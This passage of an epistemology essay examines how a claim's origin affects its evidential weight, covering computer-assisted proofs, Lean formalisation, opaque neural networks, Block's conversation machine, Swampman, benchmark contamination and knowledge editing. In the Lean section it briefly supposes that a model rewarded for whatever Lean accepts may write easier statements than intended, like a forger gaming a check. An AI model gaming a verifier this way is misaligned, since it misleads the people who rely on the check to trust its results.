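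How much a claim's origin should count depends on how well we can check the claim. Suppose source A is right 90 percent of the time, source B is right only 20 percent of the time, and our check passes every true claim but also 30 percent of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims from A, the check passes all 900 true ones and 30 of the 100 false ones, so about 97 percent of the claims that pass are true. Out of 1,000 claims from B, it passes all 200 true ones and 240 of the 800 false ones, so only about 45 percent of those that pass are true. The source of a claim therefore still matters a lot after the claim has passed this check.

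Now suppose that a stricter check passes only 0.1 percent of false claims. Claims from A that pass are then true about 99.99 percent of the time, and claims from B about 99.6 percent. In general,

P(true | passes) = r / (r + (1 − r)f),

where r is the proportion of the source's claims that are true and f is the proportion of false claims that pass. As f approaches zero, the result approaches 1 for any source that is ever right. The origin of a claim therefore loses its weight as evidence as the check approaches perfection.

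But no real check is perfect. With the stricter check, about one in 250 of the claims accepted from B is still false, compared with one in 9,000 from A. That difference might matter to an engineer designing a bridge. Even a good check is not enough if the source is bad enough. If a source is right only once in 10,000 claims, just 9 percent of its claims that pass the stricter check are true.

The calculation also assumes that false claims from A and B are equally likely to pass. This assumption fails if a source has learned how the check works. A forger who knows how an archive tests ink is more likely to get a false document past it than an honest but careless copyist is. The origin then also affects how strongly a pass supports a claim. Similarly, a language model's exam score is weaker evidence of its ability if the questions were in its training data.

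### The four-colour theorem

Going through a mathematical proof line by line seems to be a nearly perfect check, except that some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough for any map if countries that share a border must have different colours. The problem of proving this or finding a counterexample intrigued people for the next 124 years, according to the mathematicians Appel and Haken, who finally proved it with the help of a computer.

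The proof of the four colour theorem starts from the assumption that some maps need five colours. The smallest such map would have to contain at least one of a long but finite list of arrangements of countries. But a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest that needs five colours, so no map needs five. People can follow this outline, but a computer went through the arrangements, and its work was too long for a person to check by hand.

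In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changes what "proof" means. Philosophers call knowledge *a priori* if it rests on reasoning alone and *a posteriori* if it rests partly on observation, and they have usually regarded mathematics as a priori. Tymoczko compared the computer's part of the proof to an experiment. He held that mathematicians can know the theorem only a posteriori, because their knowledge "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments" (quoted in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*).

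Critics replied that much of traditional mathematics would count as empirical by this standard. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper trusts that she has copied the digits correctly, and someone who reads a long proof trusts her memory of the earlier pages. The two kinds of proof therefore differ in degree, but the difference may still be large, because a mistake in the program could easily go unnoticed if nobody can read the calculation.

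In his 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds", Burge argued, contrary to Tymoczko, that a person could know a theorem a priori by relying on a computer's proof. This fits his account of testimony, since reading a computer's output could give someone access to a theorem just as listening to a colleague does.

Burge later changed his mind about testimony, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*. He had concluded that a hearer's grounds for belief don't depend on perception, because she can keep them even when she misperceives the words. He came to think that she keeps them only because we presume that perception is generally very reliable. He now holds that all knowledge from testimony is at least slightly empirical. The same would seem to apply to a theorem that someone accepts from a computer, but it applies equally to one she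 accepts from a colleague, so it gives her no special reason to distrust computers.

When deciding whether to believe the theorem, it is more important to know how often the check passes a false proof. Mathematicians have made progress on this since Tymoczko wrote. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a new proof of the four-colour theorem, all of it checked by a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The software that helps find such a proof can be complicated and full of mistakes, because readers need to trust only the separate, much simpler program that checks the result. This is the same distinction between discovery and justification, with computers doing part of each.

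### Thurston on what a proof is for

The American mathematician William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, offers a different explanation of the controversy over the four-colour theorem. He thinks people wanted a proof that a human being could understand, and that few seriously doubted the theorem or the existing proof. He compares them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers, then realise that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than to have the list.

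Thurston argues that mathematicians succeed when they help *people* think more clearly and effectively about mathematics, and that counting theorems is a poor measure of this. His example is the derivative of a function, which can be thought of as the slope of a tangent, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what appears when a graph is viewed through stronger and stronger microscopes. The differences between these tend to disappear once someone turns them into precise definitions. A student who knows only the formal definition has learned something correct but is missing the other ways of thinking about it.

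Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of important theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Thurston says that within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He doesn't think the interesting problems had run out. He blames his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared, and his assumption that people wanted only answers, when they also wanted to understand. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to about 1,200 people and explained his way of thinking in lectures and workshops.

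Thurston had a personal stake in this argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote his essay without mentioning that he was responding to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised his work on three-dimensional spaces for giving "beautiful but insufficient hints" instead of a fully published proof. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They granted that he had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but warned that someone with his extraordinary ability should be careful about assuming that others can manage with informal explanations.

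When Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was new, Thurston observed that experts had quickly come to believe it on the basis of its main ideas, long before they could check the details. They were right about the ideas, but the first version had a serious gap that took about a year to repair.

None of this implies that the truth of a theorem depends on who proved it, and Thurston explicitly denies wanting weaker standards of proof. Mathematicians can also judge whether a proof is illuminating without knowing who wrote it. But the history of foliations suggests that readers may also need to learn the author's way of thinking, which even a correct proof can fail to convey.

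### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They cover 372 families of related results in subjects from number theory to theoretical computer science. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of intensive computation in ChatGPT Pro. About 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

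OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and affected a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, says that OpenAI found these flaws in an internal audit, and that a representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. So we can infer very little from the three withdrawals about how many errors remain.

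Independent assessment of OpenAI's AI-written math papers had barely begun in the days after their release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings. Those claims include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. Experts normally take months or years to review a result of that importance.

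It is reasonable to consider where a manuscript came from if it has no formal proof. A reader who has time to check only a few such manuscripts will want to know how often the model that wrote them makes mistakes, just as a journal editor may be more suspicious of a stranger's proof of a famous conjecture than of a specialist's routine result. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an earlier model's attempts at research problems and acknowledged that such arguments are hard to verify without expert review. A hasty review is like the check that passes 30 percent of false claims.

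A claim's origin matters much less when the claim has a formal proof. In Lean, a person or program states the theorem, defines its terms and spells out each step of the proof. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. It applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a famous mathematician, a student or a language model. The kernel could contain a mistake, but it is small and many people rely on it, so such a mistake is very unlikely to let a false proof through.

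Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Somebody might write in Lean that for every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, such that p − q ≤ 2. The error is easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. So 7 − 11 is 0, which is no more than 2. Any two different primes satisfy the condition if we take p to be the smaller, so the formal statement amounts to little more than the claim that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of this statement, but that would not prove the twin prime conjecture.

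Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and all the definitions it depends on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but the reader must know both the subject and Lean. She should also check that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms, since Lean allows users to add them. If one system writes both the statement and the proof, and its training rewards it for whatever Lean accepts, it may tend to write statements that are easier to prove than the intended ones. It would then be more like the forger than the careless copyist, and Lean's acceptance would be weaker evidence for the intended claim unless someone else had written or checked the statement.

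Lean also can't show that a result is new or that its authors have properly credited earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results OpenAI announced in August use ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A reader can verify a theorem without knowing where its ideas came from, but she needs to know that to decide who deserves credit for it.

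A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on Thurston to argue that mathematics ultimately depends on creating and communicating understanding. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. The colleague thought the paper was so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. This is one person's reaction to one paper, but it is what we would expect from Thurston's view if a system produces results much faster than people can absorb them. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on the results and improve the explanations in future releases.

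### Scientific models that nobody can see through

Scientists also use programs whose workings they can't follow. A *deep neural network*, such as a language model, is a program with many layers of weights fitted to data. Anyone with access to the weights can read them all, but usually nobody can explain in meaningful terms why they produce a particular output from a particular input. Philosophers call such a process *epistemically opaque*, and many have worried that scientists can't justify conclusions they reach with its help.

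Duede thinks this worry is often misplaced, because a network may only suggest an idea that scientists then justify in some other way. One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature, but had no definite conjecture. They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric quantities. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent by chance, so there was probably some connection. They then worked out which inputs contributed most to the network's accuracy, and three stood out.

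The mathematicians used these three quantities to define a new one, the knot's slope, and proposed a formula relating it to the signature. They constructed unusual knots that violated the formula, revised it, and eventually proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot K of a large class called hyperbolic knots,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ(K) is the signature, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) measures how narrow that space gets. So twice the signature can't be very far from the slope unless the space is very large or very narrow somewhere. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network's 78 percent turned out to come from a programming error.

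In Duede's other example, researchers trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the network gave the place with the aftershock a higher score about 85 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for the best existing theory. The researchers then looked for known physical quantities that matched the network's output. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede argues that an improved theory using these quantities doesn't need the network to justify it, because it fits basic physics, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did.

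It seems that a theory can be judged without knowing its origin as long as the test is independent of that origin. A proof about knots can be checked without reference to the network that suggested the theorem, but a theory of aftershocks has to be tested against data. If researchers choose three quantities because they match a network's predictions, and then test them on the same earthquakes they used to train the network, a quirk of those earthquakes could make a poor theory look good. They need to know something about the theory's origin to choose a fair test. Once the theory has passed a test on new earthquakes, they can judge it without considering the network.

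Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as the finding itself, as they may with a predicted protein shape. He thinks a good record on test data raises our confidence in such a prediction but generally falls short of what most sciences require. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, are more optimistic about relying on a process that nobody can follow. They discuss computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to check them all. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that someone is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process that yields trustworthy results most of the time.

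Durán and Formanek defend a version of process reliabilism, but unlike Goldman, they want researchers to be able to defend the methods they use to establish a simulation's reliability. A researcher who can do this has a reason to trust the simulation, while Norman the clairvoyant has no reason to trust his clairvoyance.

Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of support for a simulation. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can build several different models and see whether these agree, which is called *robustness analysis*. They can look at how well the same techniques have worked in the past. They can also rely on expert judgment, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak support on its own.

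Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy started from the same initial conditions. One represented individual people and their contacts, based on detailed population data. The other divided the world into a grid of small areas, assigned each to its closest airport, and modelled how infections spread as people travelled. They gave very similar times for the epidemic's peak, but the simulation based on areas had 5 to 10 percent more of the population catching the disease. The researchers attributed this difference to its simpler assumption about how people mix. Nobody can check a forecast like this against the epidemic until it has happened, which is too late for health officials to use the forecast, so they have to decide whether to trust the process that produced it.

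Durán and Formanek think the agreement gives good reason to believe that the simulations are right about the timing. The strength of that reason depends on whether the simulations would make the same mistakes. Suppose each would get the peak badly wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 4 percent of the time, and they would agree on the same wrong date even less often. But if every error came from an assumption they shared, such as how infectious the disease is, they could both be wrong 20 percent of the time and give the same wrong date each time. These two simulations differed in how they represented people and travel, so their agreement is some evidence that the forecast does not depend on those details, but it is no evidence that the assumptions the researchers built into both are correct.

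Comparing a simulation's earlier forecasts with what happened would help reveal shared errors, but the necessary data may not exist. Durán and Formanek say that in climate science, where data are too scarce for thorough validation, the justification for a simulation comes largely from expert knowledge. Experts decide which assumptions to build in and which results are plausible enough to accept. Anyone who relies on the forecast must then consider how those experts formed their judgment and whether it has been good in the past.

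## Whether equal performance shows equal knowledge

The two simulations of an epidemic in Italy gave similar dates for its peak, although they modelled people and travel differently. Two systems can even give the same answer to every question on a test and still reach their answers in completely different ways. Whether they then know the same things depends on which similarities matter. Two systems have the same *outputs* if they respond in the same way to the same inputs, the same *internal organisation* if they get from input to output by the same steps, and the same *history* if the same kind of learning, design or evolution produced them.

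A calculator that looks up sums in a stored table can give the same outputs as one that adds digit by digit, although their internal organisation differs. If a whirlwind in a scrapyard happened to assemble an exact duplicate of a factory-made calculator, the two would have the same outputs and organisation but different histories.

### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block varies the organisation while keeping the outputs the same. He argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He imagines programmers who list every conversation people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that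 begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence that he is good at chess.

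Block argues that if programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. This is his reply to the objection that programmers are responsible for everything a computer does. He also doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. If Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent merely because their psychology worked differently. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them all up, do not involve intelligence.

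A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence *is*.

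This is a good answer to those opponents. But someone might claim only that sensible conversation is good *evidence* of intelligence, and then the number of possible conversations matters. No real system could store so many, so one that responds sensibly for an hour to whatever people type must be doing something else. Block suggests that a smaller table and some clever tricks might match a typical person, whose attention wanders, but he admits that this only postpones the explosion in the number of conversations. His opponents could also amend their definition to exclude systems whose searches grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this adds a condition about what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing for.

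Block writes about intelligence, but his machine raises the same question about knowledge. If a judge asked it where the Koraku-en garden is, it could print "Okayama". Popper could say that the list contains objective knowledge, as his unread tables of logarithms do, and a judge could learn the garden's location from the reply. The case is harder for anyone who attributes knowledge from the outside, as Newell did, because the machine replies just as someone who knows would. It is also hard for Ryle, who distinguished know-how from mere drill by the ability to correct one's own mistakes, because the machine would correct itself whenever a sensible person would. A follower of Ryle who denies that the machine knows anything has to appeal to how it produces its replies.

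People who know that Vienna is the capital of Austria have stored that fact, so the machine's fault can't simply be that it stores answers. But a person can use one stored fact to answer many questions, whereas the machine has a separate entry for every conversation in which Vienna comes up. If a programmer had typed "Salzburg" in one of them by mistake, correcting it would not correct the same mistake in any other entry.

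### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by his words, because he never learned them through contact with the things they stand for.

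If Davidson is right that Swampman has no thoughts, then Swampman knows nothing, and the example reveals little about what else knowledge requires. Epistemologists who use the case usually suppose instead that he has beliefs. The case then threatens *proper functionalism*, the theory that a belief can amount to knowledge only if the believer's faculties are working properly, according to a good design plan aimed at truth. The plan may come from a designer or from natural selection, but Swampman's faculties come from neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* discusses the case in connection with Alvin Plantinga's version of the theory. Boyce and Moon (2016), in *In defense of proper functionalism*, call the objection formidable and draw on cognitive science to answer it. Other defenders change the account of functions so that a heart's function depends on what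 it now contributes to the body that sustains it, rather than on what evolution selected it for. Swampman's organs would then have functions as soon as they started working.

On Goldman's historical theory, if Swampman sees a car go past, his belief that there is a car is justified because it comes from ordinary eyesight. But if he seems to remember that a friend of Davidson's lives in Chicago, that belief is unjustified because there is no earlier justification for his memory to preserve. It seems plausible that he doesn't know where the friend lives, since he is right only because the lightning happened to arrange his brain that way. A current time-slice theorist can agree that he is too lucky to know, while insisting that his belief is as reasonable as Davidson's was.

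Luck seems to matter less for know-how. If Davidson could ride a bicycle, Swampman would stay upright from his first attempt on, and it is hard to deny that he knows how to ride. This is awkward for Stanley and Williamson, who hold that knowing how is knowing a fact. They could say that Swampman has to ride for a while before he knows how, or that luck doesn't rule out this kind of factual knowledge. Ryle's followers can say that he knows how because he has the ability.

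### Two networks that draw the same skull

In real machines, a different history usually leads to a different organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running the network on every point produces the whole picture. Each unit's responses across all the points also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the skull.

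One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Visitors did not need a goal and could choose whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by giving the same arrangement of units new random weights. They then trained it to copy the picture by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers also use to train language models.

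The two networks produce pictures that look the same, but their internal units look different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early, and later units add features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, while the image remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture.

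They call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it splits a single feature into several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect one another. Block's machine is an extreme case of fracture. The trained network probably differs from the Picbreeder network because of the order in which features appeared. Picbreeder's visitors found a symmetrical pattern long before anything looked like a skull, and everything later built on that pattern, whereas gradient descent fitted the network to the finished picture from the start.

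The networks give the same output at every point, so no question about the picture could distinguish them. Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference would matter if someone wanted to build on what a network had learned, for instance to draw a new face. That is plausible, but varying single weights shows only how each network reacts to small changes, not how quickly it would learn to draw a new face.

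Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are a toy example, and that other ways of using gradient descent might produce less fracture. In an earlier experiment, Picbreeder's own algorithm also produced more bloated networks when given a fixed target picture, so having a fixed goal may matter more than the choice of algorithm. A large language model also learns from far more than one picture, which might make its organisation more unified. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong when it was about chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but correct answers alone do not show whether it acquired a single way of adding or just had enough practice with every kind of object.

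*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) uses this work to distinguish agreement in what we observe from agreement under intervention. Networks can behave the same in everything we observe and still behave differently when someone intervenes, as Kumar and colleagues did by changing the weights.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a larger network on planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described these orbits as ellipses, which let him predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

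F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to many problems besides orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned anything like it.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, giving it the correct force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. If the network had been using forces to predict positions, these few examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor.

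A larger test, with 10,000 solar systems, used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity that the network's answers implied. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all absurd. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave answers that fitted Newton's law in every sample.

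A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have worked out the planets' masses from their positions. This might explain some of the absurd laws, but not the failure in our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest force on each orbit was 1. The planet's mass then cancels out, and the network needed only the planet's direction and relative distance from the sun. They also tried pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their motions, and the network's answers still implied a wrong law.

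Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained some of these networks further to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. A network that only has to predict a legal move can ignore differences between boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a network that only has to predict the positions of objects may never need forces.

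Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because researchers have to specify in advance what structure they are testing for. The orbit network's failure shows that it did not extrapolate in line with Newton's theory, but it does not show what the network had learned instead.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think part of the problem was how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training to teach them to handle small errors.

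What these networks learned depended on how far back they could look. When a network could use 100 earlier positions, Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal states almost perfectly, but the forces less accurately. When it could use only two positions, the forces were almost perfect and the ellipses less accurate. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δt

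r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration towards the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun.

The network that used a longer history made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, even though the other network's internal states matched Newton's theory more closely. Liu and colleagues speculate that the more Newtonian network would do better in situations very unlike its training. However, finding the forces in its internal states does not show that it could use them for a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues had tested.

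Kepler knew how the planets move, including the shape of their orbits, even though he did not know the law of force that Newton later discovered. If two systems predict the planets' positions equally well, that is good evidence that they know equally well where the planets will be, but weak evidence that they know equally well why the planets move as they do.

### Scores on questions a model has already seen

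Vafa and colleagues knew exactly what their network had learned from, because they had generated the data. People who test commercial language models usually don't know what the models were trained on. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from public software projects, and the original solutions are also online. A model has to change a program so that it passes certain tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

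Suppose two models each solve 400 of 500 problems, or 80 percent. The first had seen none of the problems before. The second had seen 200 and solved all of those, so it solved only 200 of the 300 that were new to it, or 67 percent. Despite their equal scores, we should expect the first model to do better on new problems.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. If a test accepts only the original programmers' exact solution, a model that has memorized it may pass where a better programmer would fail.

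A model's training history matters here because it helps us guess what is going on inside the model. We would need it less if we could follow the model's workings in detail. Swampman's case is different because we already know that his internal workings are the same as Davidson's, and the question is whether history matters anyway.

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, thinks that high scores would be weak evidence of intelligence even if nobody had leaked the questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he identifies intelligence with efficiency at acquiring new skills, rather than with having skills. If developers know what a task will be, they can give a system as much skill at it as they like by building in knowledge or supplying huge numbers of examples. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without being able to learn draughts.

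Chollet's measure therefore accounts for what a system started with. Roughly, it increases with the skill the system reaches and with how much the test differs from what the system has practised, and decreases with the amount of built-in knowledge and experience the system needed. A child who can play a new card game after watching two rounds would score higher than a program that needs ten million rounds to play equally well. To test for this ability, Chollet designed puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after an unstated change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

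Chollet's argument shows that equal skill is poor evidence of an equal ability to learn. It also gives a reason to doubt that a system with a high score could cope with a task its developers had not prepared it for. His distinction is important, but it does not separate knowing from not knowing. A man who needed twenty trips to learn the road to Larissa knows the way as well as one who learned it in a single trip.

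### What unfamiliar cases can reveal

A well-chosen test can rule out some explanations of a system's success without anyone looking inside the system. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a program could easily store all their products in a table. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, and any table that could be stored would cover only a tiny fraction of them. If a program correctly multiplies 50 randomly chosen pairs of 20-digit numbers, it is calculating the answers, not looking them up. The test doesn't show which method the program uses, but that may not matter, since two people can both know how to multiply while using different methods.

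Other tests can provide evidence about how a system organises what it has learned. We can change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing pencils with chickens in a sum, or one that should, such as making the doors in the Monty Hall puzzle out of glass. Vafa and colleagues used a third test, giving the network a few examples of a new task and seeing how it generalised from them. This can distinguish systems that give the same answers on the original task. It might distinguish the two skull networks, if one of them learned new faces faster.

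Failures on such tests are harder to interpret than successes. A system may have the relevant knowledge but be unable to use it in the form the test requires, and the way Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions may have caused some of their network's errors. Successes can also mislead, because the system may have already encountered a case that the examiner thinks is new. Examiners can deal with this by generating questions at random or writing them after training has finished, but they then rely on facts about the system's history as well as its behaviour. A model may also have learned to give its answers by imitating another model, a procedure called distillation, and this may not be apparent from the answers.

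No behavioural test, even one with unfamiliar questions, could distinguish Swampman from Davidson, because Swampman would say and learn whatever Davidson would have. If Swampman lacks some of Davidson's knowledge, we could find that out only by learning how Swampman came to exist.

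## Moving knowledge into, out of and between trained models

Block's conversation machine stores each conversation as a separate entry, so a programmer could correct one entry without affecting any other. People's knowledge is usually more connected. Someone who learns that a footballer has joined a club abroad will conclude that he now plays in a different league and has probably moved house. We can therefore learn something about how a trained model holds knowledge by trying to move that knowledge. If the model's knowledge comes in separate items, researchers should be able to insert or copy one item on its own. If it is more like a set of connected abilities, an item may be of little use without the rest, or other knowledge may move with it.

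### Changing one fact inside a model

Developers would like to correct a model's mistakes without training it again. *Knowledge editing* methods try to do this by altering some of its weights. One method, ROME, relies on evidence that certain layers of a language model work rather like a memory. Such a layer takes in a list of numbers k, which might represent the footballer Lionel Messi, and multiplies it by a grid of weights W. The result carries information about Messi to later layers. Suppose we want the layer to produce a different list, v*, which leads the model to name his new club. In simplified form, the edit is

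W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new weights map k exactly to v*. They give the same output as the old weights for any vector at right angles to k, so ideally the model's answers about other people stay the same.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing a fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. In one example, an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also list Prince as Nicholas's sibling. It should include Nicholas's occupation when asked what Prince's siblings do for a living, and include Nicholas when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded it. It should also list Nicholas when the question uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson. Its answers should still include Prince's real sister,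 Tyka Nelson, and its answer about who his mother was should not change.

Researchers applied three editing methods to models with between 1.5 billion and 20 billion weights. They counted only edits after which the model repeated the new fact, and only questions that drew on facts the model already had. Even so, average scores ranged from 38 to 66 percent. The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, but scores were much lower for logical consequences. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, the score for logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, which tend to have more consequences.

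The formula suggests one reason for this. The edit is tied to the list of numbers that represents Prince, and a question about Nicholas's siblings gives the layer a different list, so the edit may not affect the answer. But that can't be the whole explanation. In most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant instead of giving its old answer, so the edit had disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

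It is also often unclear what the consequences of a new fact should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing. An edit also usually comes without a source or evidence. A person who read that Seattle's Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so before revising other beliefs.

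To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues invented a world in which they could calculate the right response to any new fact. They generated sentences about people and things in it, with about 100,000 true facts, and trained a small language model from scratch on nothing else. In this world a person's education affects which job she is likely to have. Suppose 60 percent of those who attended San Salvador University are politicians, compared with 10 percent of those who attended another school. If new evidence makes it 95 percent likely that a woman went to San Salvador and not to the other school, the probability that she is a politician should be

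0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575.

Hase and colleagues edited the model and compared its answers with such calculations. When an edit should have changed the answer to another question about the same person, the edited model got the new fact right 100 percent of the time and the other answer right 1 percent of the time. For example, after one edit it answered that a woman had gone to San Salvador University but still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer. The edit didn't even make it affirm that it was *true* that she had gone there.

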